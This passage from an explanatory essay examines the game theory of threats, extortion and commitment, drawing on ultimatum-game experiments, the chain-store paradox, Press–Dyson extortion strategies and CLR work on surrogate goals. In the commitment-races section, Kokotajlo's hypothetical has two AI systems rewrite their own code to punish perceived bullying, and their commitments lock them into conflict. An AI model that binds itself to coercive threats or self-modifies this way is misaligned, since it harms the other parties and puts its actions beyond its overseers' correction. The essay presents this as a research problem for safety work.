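A target who refuses under FDT relies on the second interpretation, which holds only if the robber still reads her strategy. She can't find out whether he does by thinking harder about her own choice.

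It doesn't help if both sides try to predict each other, because they can't always both succeed. Gibbard describes two robots playing *ampeh*, a Ghanaian game in which one player tries to jump on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to avoid a match. Each robot can read the other's program. If both could predict each other in time, one would always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible.

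In *ampeh*, if both players act on their predictions, at least one prediction will be wrong. In the robbery, two pairs of predictions can come true when both players act on them. The robber may predict that his victim will pay while she predicts that he will threaten her regardless, or he may predict that she will refuse while she predicts that he will stay away. If each simulates the other, the simulations could go on forever, so one of them has to stop first and choose, leaving the other to adapt.

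### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what may happen when both sides understand this. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can largely control the other, so each has a reason to commit as early as possible.

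Committing "first" can mean committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, which an agent can predict before it is made. Suppose a robber works out on Monday that a certain target will bind herself on Friday to refuse. If he hasn't already committed himself, he will leave her alone, even though her commitment is still four days away. He would have done better to commit before he thought about her.

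In the worst case, both sides commit in ignorance of each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives the players gains in proportion to the most each could hope for. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

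The two standards can differ by a lot. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, but the first has no use for more than $5. Nash's solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her $3.33 and him $6.67, because he could hope for $10 and she for only $5. If she insists on her $5 and he insists on his $6.67, their demands add up to $11.67, even though neither set out to threaten anyone.

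*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this in time to choose better commitments, because the pressure to be first may make them commit before they have thought enough. Together they would gain by learning more about each other, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo gives two replies to the objection that people rarely threaten each other in ordinary life. People find it hard to bind themselves permanently, while a program can do it by altering its own code, and brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially where there is anarchy.

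Kokotajlo illustrated the danger of commitment races with a friend who, as a toddler, told her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. Things would have gone badly if she could have made the commitment binding. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

Such a fight can look irrational afterwards, because both sides could have done better without it. DiGiovanni argues that risking it may still have been a good gamble, given what each side believed beforehand. He expects intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are stated too confidently.

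### Does it help to choose a policy in advance?

Some people hope that agents can avoid the race by being *updateless*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given its original beliefs, even after it learns something that would make another act look better. The standard example is a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a stranger will give an agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid him $100 had it landed heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for $100. Paying now gains the agent nothing, but an updateless agent pays anyway, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $450 on average.

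An updateless agent seems to have no need to commit early, because when a threat arrives it can do whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent thoughtless commitments, such as one made by an agent who never considered some fairer division, but he denies that it ends the race to commit first. Two updateless agents avoid letting what they know about the other's demand weaken their own, so in effect they choose at the same time, like drivers in a game of chicken. Each will drive straight on if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and because they may start from different beliefs, both might do so.

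The robbery shows how two such agents can end up with a bad outcome. The robber believes that half of all targets always refuse and that the rest would pay a robber who threatens everyone. Threatening everyone earns him $2.50 on average, so he adopts that strategy.

The target believes that only one robber in twenty would threaten someone who always refuses, but that every robber would threaten her if she made exceptions for robbers who don't read strategies. Always refusing would cost her $5 on average and making exceptions would cost her $10, so she always refuses. When she and the robber meet, he loses $5 and she loses $100, even though each followed the best policy given their beliefs.

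Defenders of updatelessness object that it doesn't require ignorance. An updateless agent can learn anything, as long as it responds as its earlier self would have wanted. This is true, but its earlier self has to decide which discoveries should affect its behaviour. If a target gives in when she discovers that a robber is unresponsive, robbers gain by becoming unresponsive, but if she still refuses, she suffers the full harm whenever she meets one.

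A robber's target could try to learn everything first and then decide which information to use. But if that decision depends on what she has learned, the robber can influence it by changing what there is to learn. Greater intelligence on both sides may not help her much, since she gets better at protecting herself while he gets better at exploiting her. Similarly, a Go player who improves can beat most opponents more easily, but not a copy of herself, because the copy improves too.

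Agents who reason alike might coordinate, because each could treat its own choice as settling the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory is enough. Two agents with the same theory may still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts in their calculations. We also cannot expect all agents to settle on the most effective way of bargaining, because what is effective depends on whom they meet.

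Even if the robber and the target used the same decision procedure, it would have more than one consistent answer. It could tell robbers to threaten and targets to pay, or tell robbers to stay at home and targets to refuse. It might choose between these answers by assuming an equal chance of being in either role. If threats always succeeded, the first answer would gain $10 half the time and lose $10 half the time, for an average of zero. If one threat in a hundred ended in harm instead, the first answer would lose about 53 cents on average, so the procedure would choose the second.

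This would break the tie in the target's favor, but only if the robber also chose as though he didn't know his role, and someone that impartial probably wouldn't be a robber. The robber does know his role, which is worth $9.85 to him at the same rate of accidents.

### Stones and the rock marked $9

Supporters of refusal reply more directly that a target shouldn't reward anyone for becoming unresponsive. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should swerve if it came loose by itself, since swerving won't bring more boulders down the hill. But if somebody pushed it because he expected drivers to swerve and hoped to gain by it, swerving encourages him. On this view, a robber who has turned himself into an unthinking machine in order to get paid is like the pushed boulder, so his target should refuse to pay.

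Critics imagine replacing the proposer in the ultimatum game with a rock that has "$9" painted on it and always keeps $9 of the $10. A responder who adapts to the rock accepts the remaining $1. The rock gets nine times as much as she does, so if rational agents are the ones who end up with the most, the rock is more rational than she is.

A responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule for unfair splits accepts the rock's $1 offer just rarely enough that the rock averages slightly less than $5, so nobody who could have had a fair split gains by putting a rock in his place.

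But nobody can deter a rock, so her policy can affect only the person who painted it, and only if he thought about how she would respond. If he ignored her policy, or assumed she would accept anything, her refusals cost her money without keeping the rock away. So the reply works if someone behind the threat adapts to her policy, which is what the robber tries to avoid.

The robber can use the same reply. As he sees it, the target has committed to refusing because she expects this to stop him from threatening her, and if it does, he rewards people for becoming refusers. In a discussion of his post, DiGiovanni makes the same point about demands. An agent may reason that it should ask for less because the other side has committed to refusing high demands, but the other side may equally reason that it should accept less because the agent has committed to a high demand.

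To break the tie, the target needs a reason why the robber's commitment was an attempt to exploit her and hers was not an attempt to exploit him. The origin test provides one, since he wouldn't have become a robber if he had expected nobody to pay, and she began to refuse only because there were robbers. This may be a good reason to blame him, but it affects what he does only if he cares about it or adapts to people who do.

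A target also has to tell whether a boulder was pushed or fell on its own, and people who push boulders have a reason to hide it. A company can do something similar by sending an employee who has no authority to negotiate. The employee can't adapt to a customer's policy, but the company can adapt the instructions it gives him.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), originally made the bolder claim that an agent can easily resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days the author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method may keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. The method does protect an agent from being swayed, but if both agents use it, each commits without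 knowing what the other will do, as the robber and target did when each acted on mistaken beliefs.

Another proposal is to delay every commitment. Each side announces its commitment, and after a fixed period either makes it binding or withdraws it, depending on what the others have decided. This would prevent some accidental clashes. But the robber and the target would each want the other to withdraw, and somebody would have to stop them from making binding commitments before the period ends.

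### Many targets against one robber

A target may do better if there are other targets. Suppose an inventor can build a machine that robs all 100 people in a town on the same terms as the robber. It can't read anyone's strategy. If everyone pays, he makes $1,000. Each person who refuses costs him $15, because he misses out on her $10 and spends $5 harming her. If 66 people refuse, he still makes $10. If 67 refuse, he loses $5 and would do better not to use the machine.

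One person has little influence over the threatener. A woman who refuses while everyone else pays suffers an extra $90 worth of harm and reduces his takings from $1,000 to $985. If 67 of her neighbours are sure to refuse, she is safe whatever she does. Each person would therefore prefer to leave the refusing to others. But if all 100 can jointly commit to refusing, or if they reason so similarly that one person's decision to refuse is effectively everyone's, their policy keeps the machine away and nobody is harmed.

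This reply assumes less than the others. The inventor only has to care whether he makes money and have a rough idea of how many people will pay. He doesn't have to predict what any particular person will do, or even know who lives in the town. Someone who built the machine without considering how many people would pay would lose $500 in a town where everyone refused.

The assumption about the townspeople is stronger, since they have to be organised or alike. Threateners can also cooperate. A robber who spends $5 on harming a refuser makes other robbers' threats more believable, so robbers as a group have a reason to make sure that each of them does it. Like the targets, each robber would rather leave the expense to the others, but it is only $5, while a target who refuses alone loses an extra $90. Which side organises more easily depends on the circumstances. In the town, the targets have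 the advantage if they can meet and make an agreement before the inventor builds his machine.

### Replacing the harm

If neither side can be sure that the other will give way, they may still be able to reduce the harm done when neither does. Two countries that would otherwise fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a war would, without anyone having to die.

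This is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. In their setting, players send delegates to play a game for them and can't put probabilities on what the delegates will do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the delegates would have played.

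A related idea is for the potential victim of a threat to adopt a "surrogate goal", an extra goal such as keeping a worthless object safe. She becomes just as willing to make concessions to protect the object as to protect what she really cares about, so people who want to threaten her can threaten the object instead. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, traces the idea to unpublished work that Oesterheld did at the Center in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year.

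Suppose the robber's target hires an agent to deal with robbers and tells him to treat the bursting of a certain balloon as he would treat $100 worth of harm to her. Bursting the balloon costs the robber $4, while harming her would cost $5, so the robber prefers to threaten to burst the balloon. The agent pays 80% of the time, just as he would if the robber threatened to harm her.

| | Robber's average payoff | Target's average payoff |
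|---|---|---|
| He threatens the target | $7.00 | −$28.00 |
| He threatens the balloon | $7.20 | −$8.00 |

Both do better, and the robber gets his money exactly as often as before, so he might agree to the change. Agreeing to stop robbing people, by contrast, would cost him $7.

It also leaves the robber's existing incentive to make threats in place, and it can even give him a new one. If the agent paid only 30% of the time, the robber would lose 50 cents on average by threatening the target, so he would make no threat without the balloon. By threatening the balloon, he would gain 20 cents on average. To deter him, the agent would now have to pay less than 28.6% of the time, instead of less than 33.3%. The target could avoid this by making the balloon cost him almost as much to burst as it costs him to harm her, perhaps a cent less.

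The robber may also worry that the target will tell her agent to refuse more often, now that she loses only a balloon when he refuses. If the robber expects this, he will go back to threatening her. DiGiovanni raised a similar problem in 2023 for Yudkowsky's proposal that agents with different ideas of fairness settle on a deal that is a little worse for both. One side may refuse to take part because it expects the other to demand more once the risk of a serious fight has gone. The target could promise that her agent will refuse no more often than he would have without the balloon, but the robber would have to check what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

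Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify only afterwards. Determining whether such an improvement exists can be done efficiently in some settings but is computationally hard in others. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems or the people directing them may rule out these improvements by making incompatible commitments too early, or may weaken the other side's incentive to accept them.

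DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé asked whether agents who do assign probabilities to each other's strategies would choose to make such improvements. In their main example, two people must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree, both get 0. This can happen when each insists on their favourite slot, hoping the other will yield.

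The paper's remedy is to let the programs renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies. If the result is wasteful, each announces a set of better results that it would accept, and the programs choose one that is in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, the programs use their original strategies. Since their opening demands are the same as before, being willing to renegotiate doesn't make them look weak.

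DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. This minimum is the least a player could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, it is 1 each, which is what they get from the third slot. The proof can't guarantee them more, because they may keep disagreeing about how to divide anything above the minimum.

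The robbery shows how much this guarantee can help a target. Suppose her wallet holds exactly $10 and she can also burn money. The efficient outcomes are those in which he does no harm and she keeps or hands over some or all of the $10. His minimum payoff is therefore 0 and hers is −10. If he threatens her and she refuses, their programs can replace the harm with an outcome in which she burns her $10 and he gets nothing. She is then $90 better off than if he had harmed her, and he is $5 better off.

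That $5 was his only cost from a failed threat. With renegotiation, he loses nothing when she refuses and gains $10 when she pays, so he has a reason to threaten anyone who might conceivably pay. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each player is certain the other won't respond to an offer of renegotiation by bargaining harder. If a robber does respond that way, his target can take away his profit only by never paying, and she then has to burn $10 every time he threatens her anyway.

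## Does a reputation for carrying out threats pay in repeated play?

A robber who works the same street every week may not need a bond or a machine to make people believe his threats. Harming one shopkeeper who refuses can frighten the others into paying. Gauthier's price-cutting firm relied on the same idea. In 1978, however, Reinhard Selten showed that this strategy fails in a simple model where the number of encounters is fixed and everyone knows everyone else's payoffs.

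### The chain-store paradox

Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, retells Selten's story. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the chain can either accommodate her or start a price war. The payoffs in each town are:

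| | Chain | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters and the chain accommodates her | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters and the chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

If every competitor enters and the chain always accommodates, it earns 20 × 2 = 40. If it instead fights the first seven entrants and this deters the next nine competitors, those nine towns bring in 9 × 5 = 45, so the chain comes out ahead even if it earns nothing in the last four towns.

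Backward induction rules this out. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it accommodates and earns 2 instead of 0. The last competitor knows this and enters, whatever happened before. A price war in the 19th town therefore wouldn't prevent entry in the 20th, so the chain accommodates there too, and the 19th competitor enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, and the chain earns 40 in total.

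Selten called this a paradox because deterrence seemed more plausible to him. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that the argument works only if a competitor who has watched the chain fight every previous entrant is still sure that it won't fight her.

The robber has the same problem if he visits 20 shopkeepers in a known order, since he would walk away from the last one if she refused.

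### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Deterrence returns if competitors are slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose that the chain may be "strong", meaning it would rather fight than accommodate. A weak chain has Selten's payoffs, and only the chain knows which type it is.

One of their worked examples fits Selten's payoffs. The competitors initially believe there is a 10% chance that the chain is strong. Compared with staying out, a competitor who enters gains 1 if the chain accommodates her and loses 1 if it fights. She therefore stays out if she thinks a fight is more likely than not.

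In the last town, only a strong chain would fight, so the competitor stays out only if she thinks the probability that the chain is strong is above 1/2.

In the second-last town, a weak chain might also fight, to keep the last competitor out. But if it always fought, she would still put the probability that the chain is strong at 10% after a fight. She would then enter, and the weak chain would have gained nothing by fighting. In equilibrium, the weak chain fights just often enough that a fight raises her estimate to 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight must then be twice the chance that the chain is strong, or 20%. That isn't enough to keep the second-last competitor out, but she would stay out if she put the probability that the chain is strong above 1/4.

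The threshold halves with each additional town:

| Towns left, including this one | Competitor stays out if the chance of a strong chain is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 |

Since 10% lies between 1/16 and 1/8, the first 17 competitors stay out and the 18th enters. A weak chain then fights her one time in three. If it accommodates her, it reveals that it is weak, and the last two competitors also enter. If it fights, the 19th competitor raises her estimate to 1/4 and stays out two times in three. A weak chain earns 91 on average over the 20 towns, more than twice what it earns if everyone knows it is weak. Kreps and Wilson note that even a doubt of one in a thousand keeps competitors out while more than ten towns remain.

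The same model fits the robbery, with paying in place of staying out. A shopkeeper loses $10 by paying and $100 if she refuses and the robber harms her, so she pays if she thinks the chance of harm is above 10%. The thresholds are 10% for the last shopkeeper, 1% for the one before and 0.1% for the one before that. If the shopkeepers think there is one chance in 500 that the robber enjoys hurting people, the first 18 out of 20 pay, and he collects $180 from them. In Selten's towns, the same doubt would stop deterring entry once eight towns were left. It works for longer in the robbery because the harm threatened is ten times the demand.

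Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result from a different doubt. In their model, every chain that calculates its profits would lose by fighting, but competitors think there is a small chance that this one fights by habit. Suppose each competitor could earn elsewhere at least 75% of what she would make by entering unopposed, and would make nothing if the chain fought her. She enters only if she thinks the chance of a fight is below 25%. Each time the chain fights such an entry, it then looks more than four times as likely as before to be a habitual fighter. If competitors initially put that chance at one in a thousand, the chain can fight at most four such entries, however many towns there are. The limit is nine if they start at one in a million, and 14 if they start at one in a billion.

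The chain may be able to deter a competitor who has no doubts herself. In another of their examples, the first of two competitors knows that the chain would lose by fighting, but the chain isn't sure whether the second knows it. The chain loses 0.2 by fighting the first, but doing so has a 50% chance of keeping the second out, which is worth 1. Fighting therefore gains the chain 0.3 on average, so the first competitor stays out.

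These results depend on which doubt people start with. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing the doubt cleverly, and they saw nothing in game theory that would help with the choice. In their model, accommodating even one entrant also destroys the chain's reputation, which gives the chain more reason to defend it.

Trockel wanted to explain deterrence without assuming any uncertainty about payoffs. In his version, the chain decides how it would respond in each town before it knows whether the competitor will enter, and the competitor doesn't see that decision. If she believes the chain has decided to fight, she stays out, and the chain loses nothing by its decision. Trockel argues that changing the order of the decisions makes no real difference, but it removes the chain's chance to reconsider after seeing an entrant, which is what made its threat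 hard to believe.

### When the target has a reputation too

A shopkeeper who meets the same robber every week can also build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson study this by having a single competitor face the chain repeatedly, with each side unsure whether the other is the kind that never gives in. The result is a game of chicken, in which a player who could give in may hold out for a while, hoping the other side will give in first.

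Suppose neither the robber nor the shopkeeper gives in. Each week he spends $5 to harm her, and she loses $100 instead of paying him $10. Whoever outlasts the other will be $10 better off in every remaining week. Holding out therefore costs her an extra $90 a week, 18 times the $5 it costs him.

In a simplified version of the model, in which either side can give in at any moment, this ratio determines who has the advantage. If *p* is the chance that the robber never gives in and *q* is the chance that the shopkeeper never does, the contest is even when

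*q* = *p*^(1/18)

If she thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that he will never give in, he must think there is a 71% chance that she will never give in. If both chances are 1 in 500, a shopkeeper who is able to give in almost always does so immediately.

The stakes in Selten's towns are more balanced. When the same competitor returns each time, the exponent is 2/3. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the chain never gives in, the contest is even when the chain thinks there is about a 22% chance that she never gives in.

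The shopkeeper can therefore improve her position by making it more expensive to hurt her. If she hires a guard, so that harming her costs the robber $50 instead of $5, the exponent rises to 5/9. Against the same one-in-500 doubt, she then needs only a 3% chance of being someone who never pays.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The robber makes demands and the shopkeeper answers them, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma both players have the same moves and neither has to say anything. In 2012 William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that one player can still extort the other, using a rule that depends only on the outcome of the previous round.

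In the usual version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One of Press and Dyson's strategies guarantees that, in the long run, the extortioner's average gain over 1 is three times the other player's:

*s*₁ − 1 = 3(*s*₂ − 1)

Here *s*₁ is his average score per round and *s*₂ is hers. The number 3 is the extortion factor. He cooperates with these probabilities:

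| Previous round | His gain over 1 | Her gain over 1 | His gain minus three times hers | Chance that he cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only he cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only she cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If he cooperated in the previous round, the chance that he stops is 4/26 or 13/26. If he defected, the chance that he starts again is 7/26 or 0. These are the numbers in the fourth column divided by 26, ignoring the minus signs. In a long game he must stop cooperating about as often as he starts again, so the numbers in that column average to zero. This makes his gain three times hers, whatever she does.

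The threatened player can raise her own score only by raising the threatener's score three times as much. Her best reply is to cooperate in every round, and he then cooperates in seven rounds out of 11. He averages 3.73 points per round and she averages 1.91. If she always defects, both average 1.

Press and Dyson argued that a player who adjusts her behaviour only to improve her score will drift towards full cooperation. If she understands what her opponent is doing, she faces an ultimatum game. She can accept a quarter of the gains over mutual defection, or refuse and leave both players with little more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

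Yudkowsky's rule for unfair splits applies here. Compared with mutual defection, the extortioner gains 2 from mutual cooperation and 2.73 if she gives in. If she commits at the start to giving in with a probability below 73.3%, and otherwise always defects, he averages less than the 3 he would have got by cooperating. As before, this deters him only if he chooses his strategy with hers in mind.

### Extortioners in a population

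An extortioner does badly against another extortioner. Each tries to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything. He also does badly against tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It keeps the two scores equal, so again neither gains. The long-run scores of the player named on the left are:

| | Against an extortioner | Against someone who always cooperates | Against tit for tat |
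|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a large population contains only extortioners and people who always cooperate, and that more successful strategies spread. Extortioners do better when they are rare, but they meet each other more often as they spread. The two groups do equally well when four people in nine are extortioners, and everyone then averages about 2.52, less than if nobody extorted. A small group of tit-for-tat players can also spread among extortioners, because its members earn 3 from each other.

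Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found in 2013 that extortion is not evolutionarily stable and tends to give way to less coercive strategies. Extortioners could survive if they recognised and cooperated with each other, but other players would then evolve ways to defeat this recognition.

Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a similar conclusion for large populations the same year. They also found that extortioners can help cooperation get started, because cooperating with an extortioner earns more than defecting against him. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that large populations tend to move on to generous strategies, in which a player bears more than his share of the loss when cooperation breaks down.

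Extortion does better in very small populations. With only two players, success depends on scoring higher than the other, and an extortioner never scores lower than his partner. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion also does well when two separate populations evolve against each other, as hosts and parasites do, because extortioners never play each other. The population that evolves more slowly has the advantage, since the other adapts to it first. Robbers and shopkeepers are also separate populations, so extortioners' poor results against each other don't show that robbery can't last.

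People don't adapt as readily as the victims in Press and Dyson's theory. In 2014 Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had human participants play the repeated game against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. The extortionate programs outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous programs. Many participants refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, although this lowered their own earnings. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner loses three points for each point a participant gives up, so even a partial refusal is an effective punishment.

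### How could rejecting unfair offers evolve?

Refusing an extortioner or rejecting an unfair split lowers a person's own payoff. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) examines several models meant to explain why natural selection hasn't removed this habit.

In some of the models, a mistake costs the proposer more than it costs the responder. Suppose responders would accept $2 out of $10. A responder who rejects an offer of $1 loses $1, but the proposer who made it loses the $8 he could have kept by offering $2. Selection therefore acts more strongly against proposers who offer too little than against responders who demand too much. If mutation keeps producing both, offers may settle well above zero.

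Akdeniz and van Veelen found that the high offers in these models came mainly from an assumption about mutation. In one model, each mutant's lowest acceptable offer was drawn at random from anywhere between nothing and the whole pot, so mutants demanded half on average, whatever their parents had demanded. When they allowed only small changes from parent to offspring, average offers and demands fell a great deal.

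Weakening selection could raise the averages again, but then the models failed in other ways. Offers and demands drifted almost independently, and individuals in the same population were far more alike than real people are.

If people only ever lose by rejecting an offer, the most common minimum demand should be zero, and higher demands should be rarer. But in experiments that asked people for their minimum, more named a figure between 25% and 50% of the pot than one below 25%. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that rejecting offers must have brought some benefit that these models leave out.

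Reputation is one possible explanation for why responders reject low offers. If proposers can find out how little a responder will accept, a habit of rejecting low offers can gain the responder more than it loses, as a predictable policy of refusing did in the earlier examples. In this explanation, selection produces the habit, so the responder may feel only anger, without thinking about deterrence.

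Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente (2024), in *Changing behaviour under unfairness*, describe another way for rejection to last. Their model has a population of proposers, who offer either a fair or an unfair split, and a population of responders, who either accept every offer or reject unfair ones. More successful strategies spread in each population. The model is based on a variant of the chain-store game, with a fair offer in place of staying out.

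Responders who accept everything always do at least as well as those who reject unfair offers, so their share of the population never falls. But once all proposers are fair, the two types do equally well because there are no unfair offers to reject. Suppose a fair offer is half the money and an unfair one is 10%. Proposers do better by being fair as long as fewer than 5/9 of responders accept everything. Yudkowsky's rule sets the same limit on the probability of accepting $1 out of $10. If enough responders reject unfair offers at the start, proposers become fair before the rejecters die out, and some rejecters survive. Otherwise, all proposers end up making unfair offers and all responders accept them.

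Rejecting unfair offers never gives the survivors an advantage in this model, however, so their numbers will slowly fall if mistakes or mutations keep producing a few such offers. The model of Arioli and colleagues shows how a history of rejection can keep proposers fair for a time, but the habit of rejecting seems to last only if it benefits the individual.

People who defy robbers would disappear much faster than people who reject unfair splits. Refusing a robber costs $90 more than paying him, while rejecting an offer of $1 costs $1. If payoffs affect survival in the same way in both cases, selection acts 90 times as strongly against defying robbers. A habit of rejecting unfair splits can therefore survive on a much smaller reputational benefit.

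### When does a threatener profit?

Harming someone who refuses costs the robber $5, and he can recover the money only from people who hear about it. Suppose one later shopkeeper would pay him only if she had heard what he did. He expects to profit if there is more than a 50% chance that the news reaches her. If he works among strangers who never talk to each other, he gains nothing. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that social mobility may weaken people's incentives to build a reputation for honesty. It should also weaken a robber's incentives to build a reputation for violence.

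The robber also needs enough future targets, and he has to care about what they will pay. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often and with less time between uses. Suppose the robber expects to visit one shopkeeper a week for a very long time, and values each week's takings at a fixed fraction *f* of the previous week's. If harming a refuser makes everyone after her pay, the future payments are worth 10*f*/(1 − *f*) dollars to him now, which is more than $5 if *f* is above one third. Kreps and Wilson find the same threshold in their model, where a chain with these payoffs and a lower *f* would give way to the first entrant.

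If there is no last encounter, the robber's threats can work even when nobody is unsure of his character. Milgrom and Roberts show that when the game goes on forever and the chain is patient enough, there can be an equilibrium in which the chain would fight any entrant and everybody stays out, even though they all know that fighting is costly. But there is also an equilibrium in which the chain never fights and everybody enters. In others, the chain would fight entrants in most towns but lets a competitor into every tenth one.

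In an endless game, the robber can therefore profit from his threats, but he isn't guaranteed to. If every shopkeeper expects him to walk away, and would still expect it after he hurt someone, he gains nothing by hurting anyone. He does best when he faces a long line of separate targets who meet him once, hear what he did to the others, and think he may be cruel. Each must then decide whether to risk losing $100 to save $10, and none will meet him again to benefit from having refused.

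## How do people, governments and language models respond to threats and unfair offers?

A shopkeeper gains nothing by defying a robber he will never see again, and the same is true of a responder who turns down a dollar in a single ultimatum game. Yet people in experiments often turn down money, and some governments refuse to pay ransoms even though the kidnappers may well kill the hostages. Whether these refusals discourage demands depends on what the people making the demands know about the refusals.

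### Who rejects what

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) summarise decades of ultimatum experiments with people. Proposers offer slightly more than 40% of the money on average, and the most common offer is half.

These averages hide large differences between groups. *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, compares farmers in Kenya with students in the United States, using data that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. Proposers could offer between 0% and 50% of the sum, in steps of 10%. The table shows how many responders would accept each offer and what a proposer would earn on average if the sum were $10. The last column gives the limit on the acceptance rate from Yudkowsky's rule, above which an unfair offer earns the proposer more than an even split.

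| Offer | Students who accept | Proposer's average | Farmers who accept | Proposer's average | Limit under Yudkowsky's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 | 100% |
| $4 | 90% | $5.40 | 96% | $5.76 | 83.3% |
| $3 | 85% | $5.95 | 52% | $3.64 | 71.4% |
| $2 | 65% | $5.20 | 10% | $0.80 | 62.5% |
| $1 | 60% | $5.40 | 0% | $0 | 55.6% |

The students accept every unfair offer in the table too often to make it unprofitable. The farmers do so only for $4. They reject $3 much more often than they need to, but their proposers have no reason to go below $4. (Elsewhere the textbook puts the farmers' acceptance rate for $4 at 89%, which would still leave it as the best offer.)

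Proposers in both groups seem to have anticipated how responders would react. The most common offer was 40% among the farmers and 30% among the students, and in each group that offer earned proposers the most. So the farmers' offers may have been prudent rather than generous, although CORE Econ notes that the farmers may also have disliked inequality themselves.

This is evidence that a habit of refusing can improve offers when people expect it. But proposers could base their offers only on what they knew about the group. A farmer who would have accepted $1 received the same offers as neighbours who would have refused it, and a farmer who refused $3 lost the money without getting a better offer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether refusing benefits an individual whose own policy the proposer knows.

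It can't tell us much about nations either. The experimenters also tested people in rural Missouri, who were even more likely than the Kenyan farmers to reject low offers, and almost every proposer there offered half. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly rejected offers of more than half. Someone who refuses offers only to get better ones would never turn down $7 out of $10, but these responders may have disliked the inequality or not wanted to owe somebody a large favour.

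Responders also refuse less often when refusing does less damage. In another experiment that CORE Econ describes, the proposer made one offer to two responders. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to receive it, and the proposer got nothing only if both refused. The average accepted offer was 43% of the money with one responder and 26% with two. Armstrong similarly argued that brinkmanship stops working when the other side can find another partner.

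Responders also care about what else the proposer could have done. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher gave proposers a choice between keeping eight points out of ten and one other split. The responders' reactions to the 8:2 split depended on the alternative:

| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected 8:2 |
|---|---|
| 5:5 | 44% |
| 2:8 | 27% |
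| None, since both options were 8:2 | 18% |
| 10:0 | 9% |

This resembles the advice to respond differently to a boulder that someone pushed than to one that fell by itself. But almost a fifth of responders rejected an 8:2 split even when the proposer had no choice, so at least some of them must have objected to the result rather than to how the proposer treated them.

### Promises that people keep and threats that they drop

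The responder in these experiments usually cannot say in advance what she will refuse. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) let one player send the other a written message, so they could compare threats with promises directly.

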